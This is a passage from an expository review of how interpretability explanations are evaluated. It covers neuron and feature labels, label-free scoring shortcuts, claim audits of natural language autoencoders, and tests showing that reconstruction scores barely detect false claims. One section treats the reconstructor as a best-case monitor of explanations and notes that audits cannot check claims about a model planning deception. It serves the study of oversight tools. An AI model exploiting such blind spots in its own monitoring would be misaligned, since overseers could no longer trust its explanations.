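In the intervention test described earlier, Huang and colleagues swapped neurons' values between inputs and counted how often the answer changed to match. One task, converting miles to kilometres, depends on the concept of a number. For this task, they ranked a layer's neurons by GPT-4's score for a number label and swapped the values of the top-ranked ones. They compared the results with those from a random ranking and from a ranking by how closely each neuron's activity followed the relevant tokens. On most tasks, ranking by label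 score did about as well as ranking at random. It did better for numbers, but still much worse than ranking by activity.

The ranking by activity is an important control because it shows that groups of neurons in these layers do influence the answer. The labels were a poor guide to which ones, and a lack of influential neurons can't explain that. The tests are less informative about any single label. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing one neuron alone changed the model's behaviour, so an accurate label for one neuron might describe something with no measurable effect by itself.

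### Scoring without reading the label

If a wrong label can score well, a scorer might do well with no label at all. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested this on scores that researchers already use. The main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. Each run contains twenty activating examples and five non-activating ones, all with marked tokens. The activating examples are 17-token windows cut around the feature's strongest activation, and in 91.3% of them the peak falls on the ninth token, the middle one. The marks on non-activating examples almost never fall there.

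A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token has a mark, ignoring the label and the text, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that originally scored these features. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version of the code placed the negative ones. If the negative marks fell at random positions, the rule would score 0.880 and would not be clearly ahead of the language models. Another rule, which only counts the marks, does not depend on this inference and scored 0.969.

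The preprint also gives a bound for such rules. Let *D* be the total variation distance between the marks on positive examples and the marks on negative ones, which is 0 if both follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Any rule that uses only the marks satisfies

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + *D*)

If the test's designers gave positive and negative examples the same distribution of marks, *D* would be 0 and every such rule would score 0.5. A scorer could then beat chance only by using the words. Chen derives this remedy for fuzzing but does not implement it.

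Simulation scores have a similar problem. OpenAI's files for the GPT-2 neurons list the most strongly activating excerpts first. On 400 neurons, a rule that predicts activity throughout the first five excerpts and none in the rest scored 0.227, while GPT-4's published simulations scored 0.160. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, which favors the rule. The result is still a problem for the scoring method, because the rule doesn't identify which particular tokens are active, and a label is supposed to.

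This doesn't prove that the original scorers exploited the shortcuts. The middle-token rule gave the wrong answer on only 16 stored fuzzing items for each scorer, and on those items the language models rarely followed it. The shortcuts matter because a score of 0.838 means little on its own when a rule that ignores the label can score higher. Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about a label only if it beats the best such rule on the same items and falls to that rule's level or lower when another feature's label is swapped in.

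Some scores do meet this standard. Chen cut windows from ordinary web text at random points, so that the peak could fall anywhere, and ran simulation on them for 49 features. A commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, while the best rule based on position scored 0.015. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The labels therefore carry information about when features are active. Jev had scored higher on the stored windows for 44 of the 49 features, but those windows also differed in length and composition, so position may not explain the whole difference.

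Rare features cause a different problem. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that is active only on mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles, about 0.01% of tokens. If a test only checks whether a label predicts when the feature is active, and draws its examples at random, it may contain neither trigger. A random sample of 100 tokens would miss both about 99% of the time. When it does, every correct answer is "no", and a label about Plato or Chicago would probably do as well as the right one. EleutherAI's version of detection avoids this by deliberately including passages that activate the feature.

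Zhang and Wang also object that a yes-or-no test does not check whether a label separates strong activations from weak ones. Suppose a feature is strongly active on "Socrates" and weakly active on the names of other philosophers. A label that reverses this order implies the same yes-or-no answers as the correct label, so it gets the same score. Simulation would score the reversed label lower, because its score is a correlation, which depends on the size of the activations. This matters if the strongest activations have the most influence on the output, as they generally do in the neurons that Goodfire studied (described below).

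An average over many labels can mislead too, since it usually gives every feature equal weight. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found that the features that supplied the most activation were systematically harder to interpret than the rest. In the median autoencoder, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, supplied 7.8% of the total activation on a given input, and in some autoencoders they supplied over 30%. A high average score may therefore come mostly from features that contribute little to the activation on any one input.

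### When a neuron is active and what it adds

All of these tests concern the inputs on which a neuron or feature is active. A label can pass them without describing the neuron's effect on the model. In the networks described here, a neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the model's running state, which can make particular next words more likely.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a post from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, L28 n2760, that adds the token "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when the neuron is active does not mention John. That description comes from a database covering every neuron in the model, which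 Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) present in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They report that the descriptions match a human expert's in quality on automated metrics.

This need not be a contradiction. A password tool and a Gospel have little in common as inputs, and a description based on the inputs may well focus on a shared topic and miss the shared output. The description could even be accurate about when the neuron is active but still mislead someone who took it as an account of what the neuron contributes to an answer. EleutherAI had the same problem in 2024 with a feature that was active on assorted function words and punctuation. Its labelling model could not interpret the examples until it also received a list of the tokens that the feature promotes, such as "her" and "she".

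We cannot tell from one example how common such omissions are, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, are otherwise optimistic about neurons. They estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But when choosing neurons for safety applications, they combine the automatic description with the passages that activate the neuron most and a readout of what it adds to the output.

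Goodfire, an interpretability company, makes a stronger case for neuron descriptions. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of its researchers, estimated that about 70% of neurons in a random sample of 500 from GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not convinced. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that they have understood all of it.

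The company followed in November with tests on a much newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions from the results. Given a description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Both results compare well with those for the older labels, but the judge only had to distinguish activating passages from random text, and an overly broad label can pass that test. The written text shows that a description includes at least one strong trigger for the neuron, but there may be others.

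In their third, more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then used the description to simulate the neuron's activity token by token where it is strongly active. The simulation undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. Errors in this test count more when they do more harm to the model's predictions, whereas a correlation treats harmful and harmless errors alike. The test covers only strong activations, but this matters less because Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence there.

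Even so, the simulation only has to supply one number, the neuron's activation. The model still multiplies it by the neuron's fixed list of numbers, so a correct activation for L28 n2760 would make "John" more likely even if the description never mentioned the name.

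## Checking each claim against the source text

Researchers can check many of an activation explanation's claims against the source text, although they can't score the explanation on new text. In a *claim audit*, a language model splits each explanation into claims and judges whether the source text supports each one, and the researchers count the verdicts. Lek and colleagues audited four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and found no support for more than three-quarters of the claims they assessed. Yet a second judge, given only the explanations, could usually tell what the texts were about.

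### How an audit counts claims

Lek and colleagues' judge gives each claim one of four verdicts. A claim is supported if the source text states or reasonably implies it, contradicted if the source text contains something incompatible with it, and unsupported if neither applies. Predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation are marked "not assessed" and left out of the count. The judge must quote the exact words that support or contradict a claim.

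The museum explanation used so far is too short to give a useful count. Here is a longer one, also invented, for the same news item about the Ellerby Museum, which reopened on Saturday after a three-year renovation:

> The text is a news report on a museum reopening after building work. The museum in the text is the Thornby Museum, and the day is Friday. The director is Helen Marsh. The first visitors queued in the rain. The mayor attended. The museum has a railway collection. The renovation cost £4 million. The model predicts a quotation from the director next.

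The first sentence makes three supported claims: that the text is a news report, that it concerns a museum reopening, and that building work came before the reopening. The second sentence contradicts the news item on the name and the day. The next five sentences add one unsupported claim each. The last sentence is a prediction, so the judge leaves it out. In total, the judge assesses ten claims, of which three are supported, two contradicted and five unsupported.

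*Assertion risk* is the contradicted and unsupported claims as a share of all assessed claims:

assertion risk = (2 + 5) / 10 = 70%

*Confabulated token coverage* is the share of the explanation's tokens that these seven claims occupy. A token counts once even if it belongs to two claims. If every word were one token, the explanation would have 60 tokens, and the six sentences in the middle would have 38 of them:

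token coverage = 38 / 60 = 63%

The other 37% includes the nine-word prediction, so not all of it is supported. Only 13 of the 60 words are in the sentence that the news item supports.

Assertion risk depends partly on how the judge splits sentences into claims, so two audits can differ by several points for that reason alone. If the judge treated the queue and the rain as two claims, the risk would be 8/11, or 73%. If it merged the reopening and the building work into one claim, the risk would be 7/9, or 78%. The measure also treats errors and additions alike. The news item contradicts "Thornby", but the museum may well have a railway collection that the reporter didn't mention. Counting only contradictions would give 20%.

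### Themes, details and repetition

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text like that used in pretraining. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the verifiable claims from its explanations, judged whether the text supported each one, and rated how specific it was. The most general claims described themes, such as that a passage concerned historical records of the Joseon dynasty. More specific claims named an entity, such as the historical figure Jungjong, and the most specific gave details such as supposed quotations.

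The source text supported claims about themes more often than claims about details. Even the false claims were usually related to the text. For example, the verbalizer correctly identified the subject of a passage about Korean historical records, but it also referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the official annals of the Joseon dynasty. The annals are a likely source for that subject, but the passage didn't mention them.

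Themes would probably be right more often than details even if the verbalizer were guessing, because a theme like "historical records" fits many passages, while a particular king fits few. One could measure this advantage by judging the same explanations against the wrong passages and counting how many themes still passed. But guessing can't account for all of the NLAs' success with themes, since explanations carry information about their own source text. In a test by Denamganaï, a reconstructor used each explanation to pick the matching activation out of 40 and succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance.

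Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and counted how many of the earlier explanations contained each claim in the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. The team therefore trusts a specific claim more if it appears at several positions. They also trust themes more than details.

This is a sensible rule of thumb, but ten explanations that agree are weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be, because the same verbalizer wrote them all and activations at neighbouring tokens share much of their content. If the verbalizer tends to write "Thornby" for small English towns, for instance, the name could appear in all ten. Themes may also recur more than details do because there are fewer ways to phrase them. In that case, recurring claims would be true more often partly because they are more general, and repetition would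 be weaker evidence for a particular name. To test this, one would have to check whether recurring names are correct more often than names that appear only once.

### Deleting a claim and changing it

Another way to check claims is to use the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted one claim at a time from an explanation, used the reconstructor to convert the shortened text into an activation, and measured how much the reconstruction error increased. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one. Among the false claims, deleting one related to the text increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one.

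Both trends are noisy on individual transcripts, and the team calls the reconstructor only a weak verifier of single claims, so a researcher can't rely on it to spot false claims without a judge. If deleting a claim barely changes the error, the claim might be false, another sentence might repeat it, or it might be true but contribute little.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the test measures how close a claim is to the text, and that truth matters only because true claims tend to be the closest. Their evidence is that related and unrelated false claims fare differently. If reconstruction depended on truth, they say, both kinds would fare equally badly. This seems to be the better reading of the averages. The *Sillok* would then be another false claim, like Sarah's marbles, that can earn reward because it is close to the text.

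Dingeto tried a stricter version on the released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, changing each claim to a false alternative and leaving everything else alone. This is like replacing "Thornby" with "Ashcombe", whereas deleting "It names the Thornby Museum" would remove the mention of a museum along with the false name. A reconstruction score of 0 meant a match no better than with an unrelated activation, and 1 meant a perfect match. The unedited explanations scored 0.84. Across 1,517 specific claims, the change lowered the score by more than 0.02 for 4.2%, more than 0.05 for 2.1%, and more than 0.10 for 1.6%.

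So the reconstruction detectably depended on about 2% of the specific claims. Dingeto treats this as a lower bound because reconstruction is an insensitive test. In a control, it recovered a topic that the activation did encode only 28% of the time. Even so, the result helps explain the deletion test. Much of what a true or related claim contributes may be its general subject, which stays the same when only the name changes. Paraphrasing the explanations left the reconstruction largely intact, while masking their content words ruined it, which fits the idea that the score depends on the gist. Similarly, in Denamganaï's retrieval test, the reconstructor picked the right activation 95.0% of the time with the original explanations and 94.9% with versions that had one false claim inserted.

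So neither test can replace checking the claims against the source text. A researcher who keeps only the claims that affect the reconstructor's output will keep some false ones and throw out many specific claims without learning whether they are true.

### Three judges

Lek and colleagues separately score how much a reader can learn from an explanation and how well it is written, which an audit of its claims doesn't measure. They use DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as three separate judges. The source-support judge receives the source text and the explanation, and gives the verdicts described above. The writing judge receives only the explanation, and marks unclear wording, contradictions, and needless repetition or filler. The utility judge also receives only the explanation, and uses it to answer questions about the text or the target model.

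The utility questions come in three groups. In the first, the judge classifies the source text in 12 ways, including by topic, sentiment, tense and whether it contains a particular name. There are 112 texts for each task. In the second, the judge picks the true 32-token continuation of a text from ten candidates. In the third, it predicts whether the target model answered a user, refused or asked for clarification.

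The results below cover the four released NLAs and three that Lek and colleagues trained with the standard recipe. All figures are percentages.

| Target model | NLA | Classification accuracy | Continuation accuracy | Assertion risk | Token coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | released | 79.4 | 98.0 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | released | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | released | 85.7 | 98.2 | 76.3 | 55.4 |
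| Llama-3.3-70B | released | 82.7 | 99.0 | 76.4 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | retrained | 79.7 | 97.6 | 83.7 | 68.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | retrained | 84.2 | 96.2 | 77.8 | 44.2 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | retrained | 77.5 | 96.0 | 81.3 | 41.5 |

For the released Qwen NLA, more than 90% of assessed claims lacked support, yet the utility judge classified the text correctly about 80% of the time, partly because most of the questions don't depend on details. If an explanation says that Sarah gives away marbles when the text is about Alice and her apples, the judge can still correctly report the tense, the topic and the presence of a person's name. It can also choose the right continuation if the other candidates are about different subjects. The classification figures should also be compared with chance, since the tasks have between 2 and 14 options and a random guess between two options is right half the time.

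Lek and colleagues therefore added a test that an explanation can't pass by giving only the theme. They paired similar source texts and wrote a question with a different answer for each. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" is paired with "Bob lent Alice a book", and the question is who lent the book. For each of 658 such pairs, they gave the judge the right explanation in one case and the other text's explanation in the other, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the right answer. Explanations that mention only the lending of a book score zero, because swapping them doesn't change the probability.

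The score, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, rose from 0.6–1.1 at the start of reinforcement learning to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred updates, so the explanations did come to include details specific to their texts. However, most of the score came from the wrong explanation misleading the judge, and most of the rise came from it misleading the judge more strongly. The benefit of having the right explanation instead of none rose from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49. Without an explanation the judge was at chance. If that means a probability of one half, the right explanation raised the typical probability of the right answer to roughly 60–67% at the start and 68–82% later. Even with the right explanation, the judge still often couldn't tell who had lent the book.

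In one of the paper's examples, the source text gives Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen explanation gives his real name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The source-support judge marks these names as contradicted, and the writing judge marks the conflict between them as a defect in coherence. The explanation is right that the text is about someone's real name, and it may also have part of the spelling right, since "Gellell" and "Ellzell" both resemble "Grizzell". If so, the activation held fragments of the name, and the verbalizer completed them incorrectly.

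The writing judge found an average of 2.45 defects per explanation for the released Qwen NLA, 1.78 for the smaller Gemma, and fewer than two for each of the other released NLAs. The three retrained NLAs averaged between 1.38 and 1.63. Like any fluency check, it would have passed an explanation that gave only "Kristopher Ellis", as long as the sentence was complete.

### Whether training adds false claims

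The share of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had thought that further training might reduce confabulation, because deleting true claims hurts reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and report that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved.

Their headline evidence is a correlation between FVE and a "confabulation index" over the course of training. It was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. These numbers sound decisive, but any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, however small one of the rises is. The index also mixes assertion risk with writing defects, each relative to its value when reinforcement learning began:

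index = ½ × (risk / initial risk + defects / initial defects)

Suppose that risk rises from 72% to 83%, and writing defects rise from 0.7 to 1.5 per explanation. These values are invented, but they are in line with the changes in the paper, where defects rose by 0.71 to 1.00. The index becomes ½ × (1.15 + 2.14), or about 1.65. Nearly nine-tenths of the increase comes from the writing defects. A strong correlation with the index is therefore mostly evidence that the writing got worse, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found.

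Lek and colleagues do report that assertion risk rose on its own, though by much less. Averaged over the second half of training, risk and token coverage were each at most 11 points above their starting values. Flow-NLA, the alternative training method, kept both near or below those values. The disagreement is therefore between a rate that stayed roughly flat and one that rose by up to 11 points from an already high level.

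Several differences between the studies could account for a gap of that size. One used Claude models and the other much smaller open ones. The Claude verbalizer first learned from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, while Lek and colleagues' verbalizers learned from summaries by an open Qwen model. The judges differed too, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their judge sometimes put claims in the wrong category. Two NLAs for the same target model can also differ by almost as much as the disputed rise. The released Qwen NLA had an assertion risk of 92.6%, against 83.7% for the retrained one. Half of the weight in the released NLA's reinforcement learning went to activations from chats, while the retrained one used only web text.

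The two measures also define errors differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe their rate as one of verifiably false claims, while assertion risk includes everything the source text doesn't support. A verbalizer that becomes more specific will therefore tend to score worse on assertion risk. If the museum explanation replaced its correct remark about building work with an invented architect, the risk would rise from 70% to 80% without adding a contradiction. The test with paired texts suggests that explanations did become more specific during training, which may account for some of the rise in risk. Worse writing might also increase the measured risk, because a judge could find garbled sentences harder to match to the source text.

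Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps. They report that all their measures, including the percentage of claims about the text that were accurate, improved in the first 100 steps. After that, some kept improving while others stayed flat or declined. Their curves average over four variants of the training recipe, so they don't show the results for the standard recipe alone. By contrast, Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, found that claims became less plausible during training, though a plausible claim need not be true.

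The studies may also be describing different parts of training. Accuracy could improve while the verbalizer is still learning to use activations, then level off or fall as it learns which invented claims help the reconstructor. Lek and colleagues trained for about 1,600 updates, more than three times as long as Bazzani and Mossing. The direct way to settle this would be to apply one judge, with one set of definitions, over the training of both the Claude and the open NLAs, but nobody has done so.

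Whichever trend is right, most of the unsupported claims were there before reinforcement learning began. The retrained NLAs ended with assertion risks of 78–84% after a rise of at most about 11 points, so they must have started at around two-thirds or higher. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a flat rate, which they say makes it less likely that reinforcement learning directly encourages confabulation. The problem may instead come from the preparatory stage and its detailed summaries, which Zhang and Turner also count among the method's potential problems. If the verbalizer learned to invent details at that stage, reinforcement learning did little to correct this, and in the open models it seems to have made it somewhat worse.

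### Wrong about the text and right about the model

An unsupported claim can still be informative about the target model. In the explanation of the carrot couplet, an audit would count the rabbit as unsupported because the prompt hadn't mentioned one. But the model went on to use the word "rabbit". When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, they could change the rhyme.

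The "not assessed" verdict only partly deals with such cases. If the museum explanation predicts a quotation from the director, Lek and colleagues leave the prediction out. If it states that the text quotes the director, the judge will mark the statement as unsupported, even though both versions may come from the same expectation in the target model. The preparatory summaries mix remarks about the text with remarks about what must follow, so verbalizers probably confuse the two fairly often. Some of the measured risk may therefore come from expectations stated as facts about the text. Such expectations can't explain the three names for Jonn Hart, because his real name was already in the text.

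The opposite mistake is also possible, because the judge would mark "Ellerby" as supported even if the verbalizer had guessed it. A correct guess is much more likely for a common theme, such as a museum reopening after building work, than for a name.

All of these percentages also depend on a language model's verdicts. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their study relies on automated judgments, and comparing a sample of them with human ratings would show how often the judge is wrong. Requiring the judge to quote the source text guards against careless approval, but it may also lead the judge to reject true claims about tone or genre, for which no single phrase is evidence. The judge would then overstate the risk, especially for claims about themes, which Anthropic's audit found most reliable.

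Neither audit covers claims about the model's processing. Lek and colleagues exclude them, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their results characterize confabulation only for claims about the input text. A claim that the model was planning to deceive the user would therefore not change the assertion risk, whether the claim was true or invented.

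## Experiments that separate a true explanation from a plausible one

An audit counts the false claims in finished explanations, but it can't show where the true ones came from. A verbalizer may have recovered "museum" from the activation, or it may have guessed the word from its usual outputs or the wording of a question. Experiments can distinguish these cases by changing one thing at a time (the training text, a single claim, the activation or the question) and checking whether the score changes. In several such experiments, false text scored almost as well as the usual text, and so did answers produced without any activation.

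### Training on false summaries

An NLA's verbalizer starts by imitating summaries that Claude wrote. Zhang and Turner had Claude write false summaries instead and trained an NLA on those. Denamganaï cites their result as a sign that the reconstruction objective doesn't select against false claims.

The target model was Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and Turner used Anthropic's released training code with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. They had Claude write ordinary summaries for the control NLA. For the other NLA, they had it find the features that mattered most for predicting the next words, then write something related to them but entirely false. For a text advertising a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude's summary traced them to fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. Zhang and Turner then trained both NLAs with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for reconstruction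 as usual.

Zhang and Turner ran both NLAs on 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split each explanation into claims and scored every claim from 0 (false) to 1 (true), with partial credit in between. They call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, because they have no way to check whether it is true of the model's computation. (For Jacovi and Goldberg, the word means convincing to people.)

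| Summaries used at the start | Final FVE | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA's claims were 99.3% implausible, but this lowered its FVE by only 0.02. The two reconstruction scores alone could not have shown that one NLA made ten times as many true claims as the other. The control doesn't seem to have been unusually bad, since its 7.6% is close to the 7.4% of claims that the source text supported in Lek and colleagues' audit of the released Qwen NLA.

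However, the text was more informative than the figure of 99.3% suggests. Even in the false summaries, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the source text correctly and then attached a false remark to it. A judge gives such a claim little or no credit, but the reconstructor can still use the quoted word. That word seems to help reconstruction a lot. When Zhang and Turner trained another NLA on only the last paragraph of each ordinary summary, which is about the final token, its FVE reached 0.67.

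The false claims also stayed close to the subject of the source text. One source text was about following a set on a squat machine with a manual exercise, and the NLA trained on false summaries described a book about exercise programmes for rehabilitation. The book was invented, but the topic of exercise was correct. The experiment therefore shows that an NLA can reconstruct activations well with hardly any true sentences, but not that it could do so from text without any accurate information.

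Reinforcement learning did largely remove the effects of two milder changes to the summaries. In the first, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", adapted from the Roman senator Cato. It is implausible that Qwen holds this view, so the sentence had to come from the summaries. After the preparatory stage, the verbalizer added it to every explanation, but it disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In the second, Claude used metaphors to express a love of Carthage in the summaries, which made it harder to separate from the rest of the text. Carthage appeared in 9% of explanations after 100 steps and in 0.6% after 200.

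These results fit the earlier point that useless text takes up limited space, which was 150 tokens per explanation here. An invented book about exercise can stay in an explanation because it helps the reconstructor. Being true is not enough to keep a claim in, since the control NLA's plausible claims fell by almost two-thirds.

A quick follow-up experiment trained a verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens of the source text instead of summarizing it. It quoted badly. Given a passage of paleo diet recipes, it wrote a different passage about paleo diets that ended on the same word fragment, "macaron". Its FVE after reinforcement learning was 0.67, about the same as an NLA trained on summaries. The person who ran the experiment had little confidence in the details, but it is another case of very different texts getting similar scores.

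These results come from one small model and a small dataset, and the plausibility figures depend on one judge. Larger models may do better. Zhang and Turner point out that Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than theirs, 0.61, although 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were plausible. The judges were different, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but a better reconstruction clearly did not come with more true claims here.

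### One false claim in an otherwise identical account

Zhang and Turner changed what the verbalizer learned to write, while Denamganaï, in the test described earlier, changed the finished explanations of a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The original explanation always scored better on reconstruction than explanations of other conversations, but it scored better than explanations with one false claim only 60.2% of the time.

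The test used one activation from near the end of each of 40 conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. It compared each explanation with up to eight alternative explanations.

For the harder test, a language model that had not taken part in the NLA's training rewrote each explanation so that one claim changed while the grammar, length and tone stayed the same. In one case it replaced "trademark" with "copyright" in an explanation of a conversation about trademark compliance, and left the other eight claims alone. Some rewrites only swapped in a near-synonym, such as "advantages" for "benefits". A judge model therefore checked whether the meaning had really changed, and it confirmed this for only 48% of the rivals. The 60.2% comes from the confirmed rivals, over 35 conversations. With its standard error of 6.7 points, the usual 95% interval is

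60.2 ± 1.96 × 6.7 = 60.2 ± 13.1, or 47.1% to 73.3%

Denamganaï got nearly the same range, 47.1% to 72.8%, by resampling the conversations. Both ranges include 50%, the rate for guessing. If further conversations gave results with the same average and spread, about 58 conversations would be enough to exclude 50%. A slightly larger study could therefore settle whether the score detects false claims at all. The score would probably still not be a dependable check, because even at 72.8% accuracy it would choose wrongly more than a quarter of the time.

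Some hints suggest that the score is weakly sensitive to meaning. Denamganaï also replaced single words mechanically, without trying to make any claim false. The original beat these versions between 48.0% and 50.9% of the time, depending on how the replacement was chosen. Denamganaï had predicted the opposite, that fluent false claims would be harder to reject than mechanical swaps.

The outside model's unfamiliar wording is unlikely to explain the result. When that model reworded explanations without changing their meaning, the reconstruction typically moved only 2.1% of the way towards the reconstruction for a different conversation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% of the way.

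Some geometry explains why a single claim matters so little. On average, the reconstructed vector points about 22° away from the real activation. Changing one word turns it by about 1.6°, in a direction nearly perpendicular to the existing error. If the direction were exactly perpendicular, the new error would satisfy

cos(new error) = cos 22° × cos 1.6°

which gives about 22.06°. The error would grow by only 0.06°, and this is also the average increase that Denamganaï measured for rivals with one false claim. An explanation of a different conversation increased the error by 23.86°. Light paraphrases, which kept every claim the same, increased it by 1.78°, about thirty times as much as the false claim did. The score thus penalizes a correct account in new words far more than an incorrect account in the old words.

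The test's biggest weakness is still that the verbalizer's original text may be false, which leaves no right choice. Suppose that only half of the altered claims were originally true, and that the reconstructor chose the original half the time on the rest. To reach 60.2% overall, it would have to choose the original about 70% of the time when the claim was true. The overall score could also be too high, because the reconstructor learned from this verbalizer's text and may favour its wording even when the claim is false.

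Denamganaï regards the reconstructor as a best case for a human monitor, since it was trained with the verbalizer and can compare each account with the real activation. The analogy is imperfect because a person who had the explanation could identify an exact copy of it among any set of candidates without knowing anything about the activation. The test measures whether the reconstruction score changes in response to one false claim. This still matters because the verbalizer is trained on that score.

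Every rival was also about the contents of the conversation, so someone could have caught the false claims by reading it. Denamganaï acknowledges this and has not yet run the comparison with a monitor that is given only the conversation. The work is a single-author draft that uses one checkpoint and one random seed, and it does not test claims about a model's plans.

### Right answers without the activation

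An explanation can also be true without having come from the activation. Li and colleagues asked whether standard tests of verbalizers require privileged information, meaning information that only the model's internal states can reveal. They studied two methods older than NLAs. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a verbalizer on LatentQA's questions and gives it the activations at every token position of one layer. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into the prompt of a model with no such training.

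The test questions are about facts related to something in the input. For example, the target model might process a fragment about "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and the verbalizer, which receives only the activations, has to name the country's currency. Other questions are about which sport an athlete plays or which company developed a product.

As a control, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the same model the input text and the question, but no activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, this copy averaged 64% accuracy over six tasks, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. On Ministral-8B, the text-only copy scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. A score of 64% on these tasks is therefore no evidence of privileged information.

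The verbalizers never received the input text, so they must have used the activations to identify its topic as New Zealand. But a verbalizer that had identified the topic could then supply "dollar" from its own training.

To test whether the questions could be answered by first recovering the input text from the activations, the researchers trained a separate model to recover the text from activations at layer 15. An ordinary model then answered the questions from the recovered text. With activations from every position, the recovered text matched the input almost word for word, and the answers were right 64% of the time on average, the same as LIT's.

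With only one activation, as in an NLA, the recovered text kept the structure but got details wrong. "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", and a release date of May 2, 2003 became September 23, 2003. These errors closely resemble NLA confabulations, although the model that made them was trained only to recover text and had no summaries by Claude to imitate. So Claude's detailed summaries are probably not the only cause of invented details, since a fluent model that has to write a complete sentence from partial information will make up what is missing.

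### Facts that only the target model has learned

A stricter test uses facts that the target model has and the verbalizer lacks. Li and colleagues invented 72 people and gave each one a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They trained the target model on 250 biographies and 250 interviews per person, but the verbalizer never received this text. At test time, the target model read only "My name is" followed by a name, and the verbalizer answered questions from the resulting activations.

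The data comes in three versions. In the first, the attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The second shuffles the attributes among the people, which makes Aziz a French skier. The third invents everything, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

With Llama as both target model and verbalizer, LIT named the right country 72% of the time in the first version, 3% in the second and 0% in the third. The target model had learned the made-up facts, since it got the made-up countries right 86% of the time when the researchers prompted it directly.

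The researchers also took activations from the target model that had learned the shuffled facts and scored LIT's answers against the original, unshuffled ones. The country matched 94% of the time. The target model had learned that Aziz was French, but the verbalizer answered with the country his name suggests. The 72% in the first version could therefore have come almost entirely from names.

The zeros for the made-up facts are harder to interpret, because nothing in the prompt "My name is Gravos Brixuna" requires the model to recall his favourite food. In a later version with 200 made-up people, the target model completed sentences about favourite foods with 91% accuracy, but a probe on its activations identified the food only 38% of the time. If the activation didn't contain the fact, even a perfect verbalizer could not have reported it, but the verbalizer still should not have presented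 a guess as information from the activation.

The researchers also reversed the test. They taught the made-up facts to the verbalizer and took activations from an ordinary Llama that had never encountered them, so a faithful verbalizer would have reported none of these facts. LIT gave the "right" answer between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, and averaged 27%. When both models had learned the facts, the average was 24%. This comparison is rough, since the second test used people who were new to the verbalizer. There were also at most ten possible answers per attribute, so some matches would be luck. But LIT's accuracy evidently didn't depend on whether the target model knew the answer.

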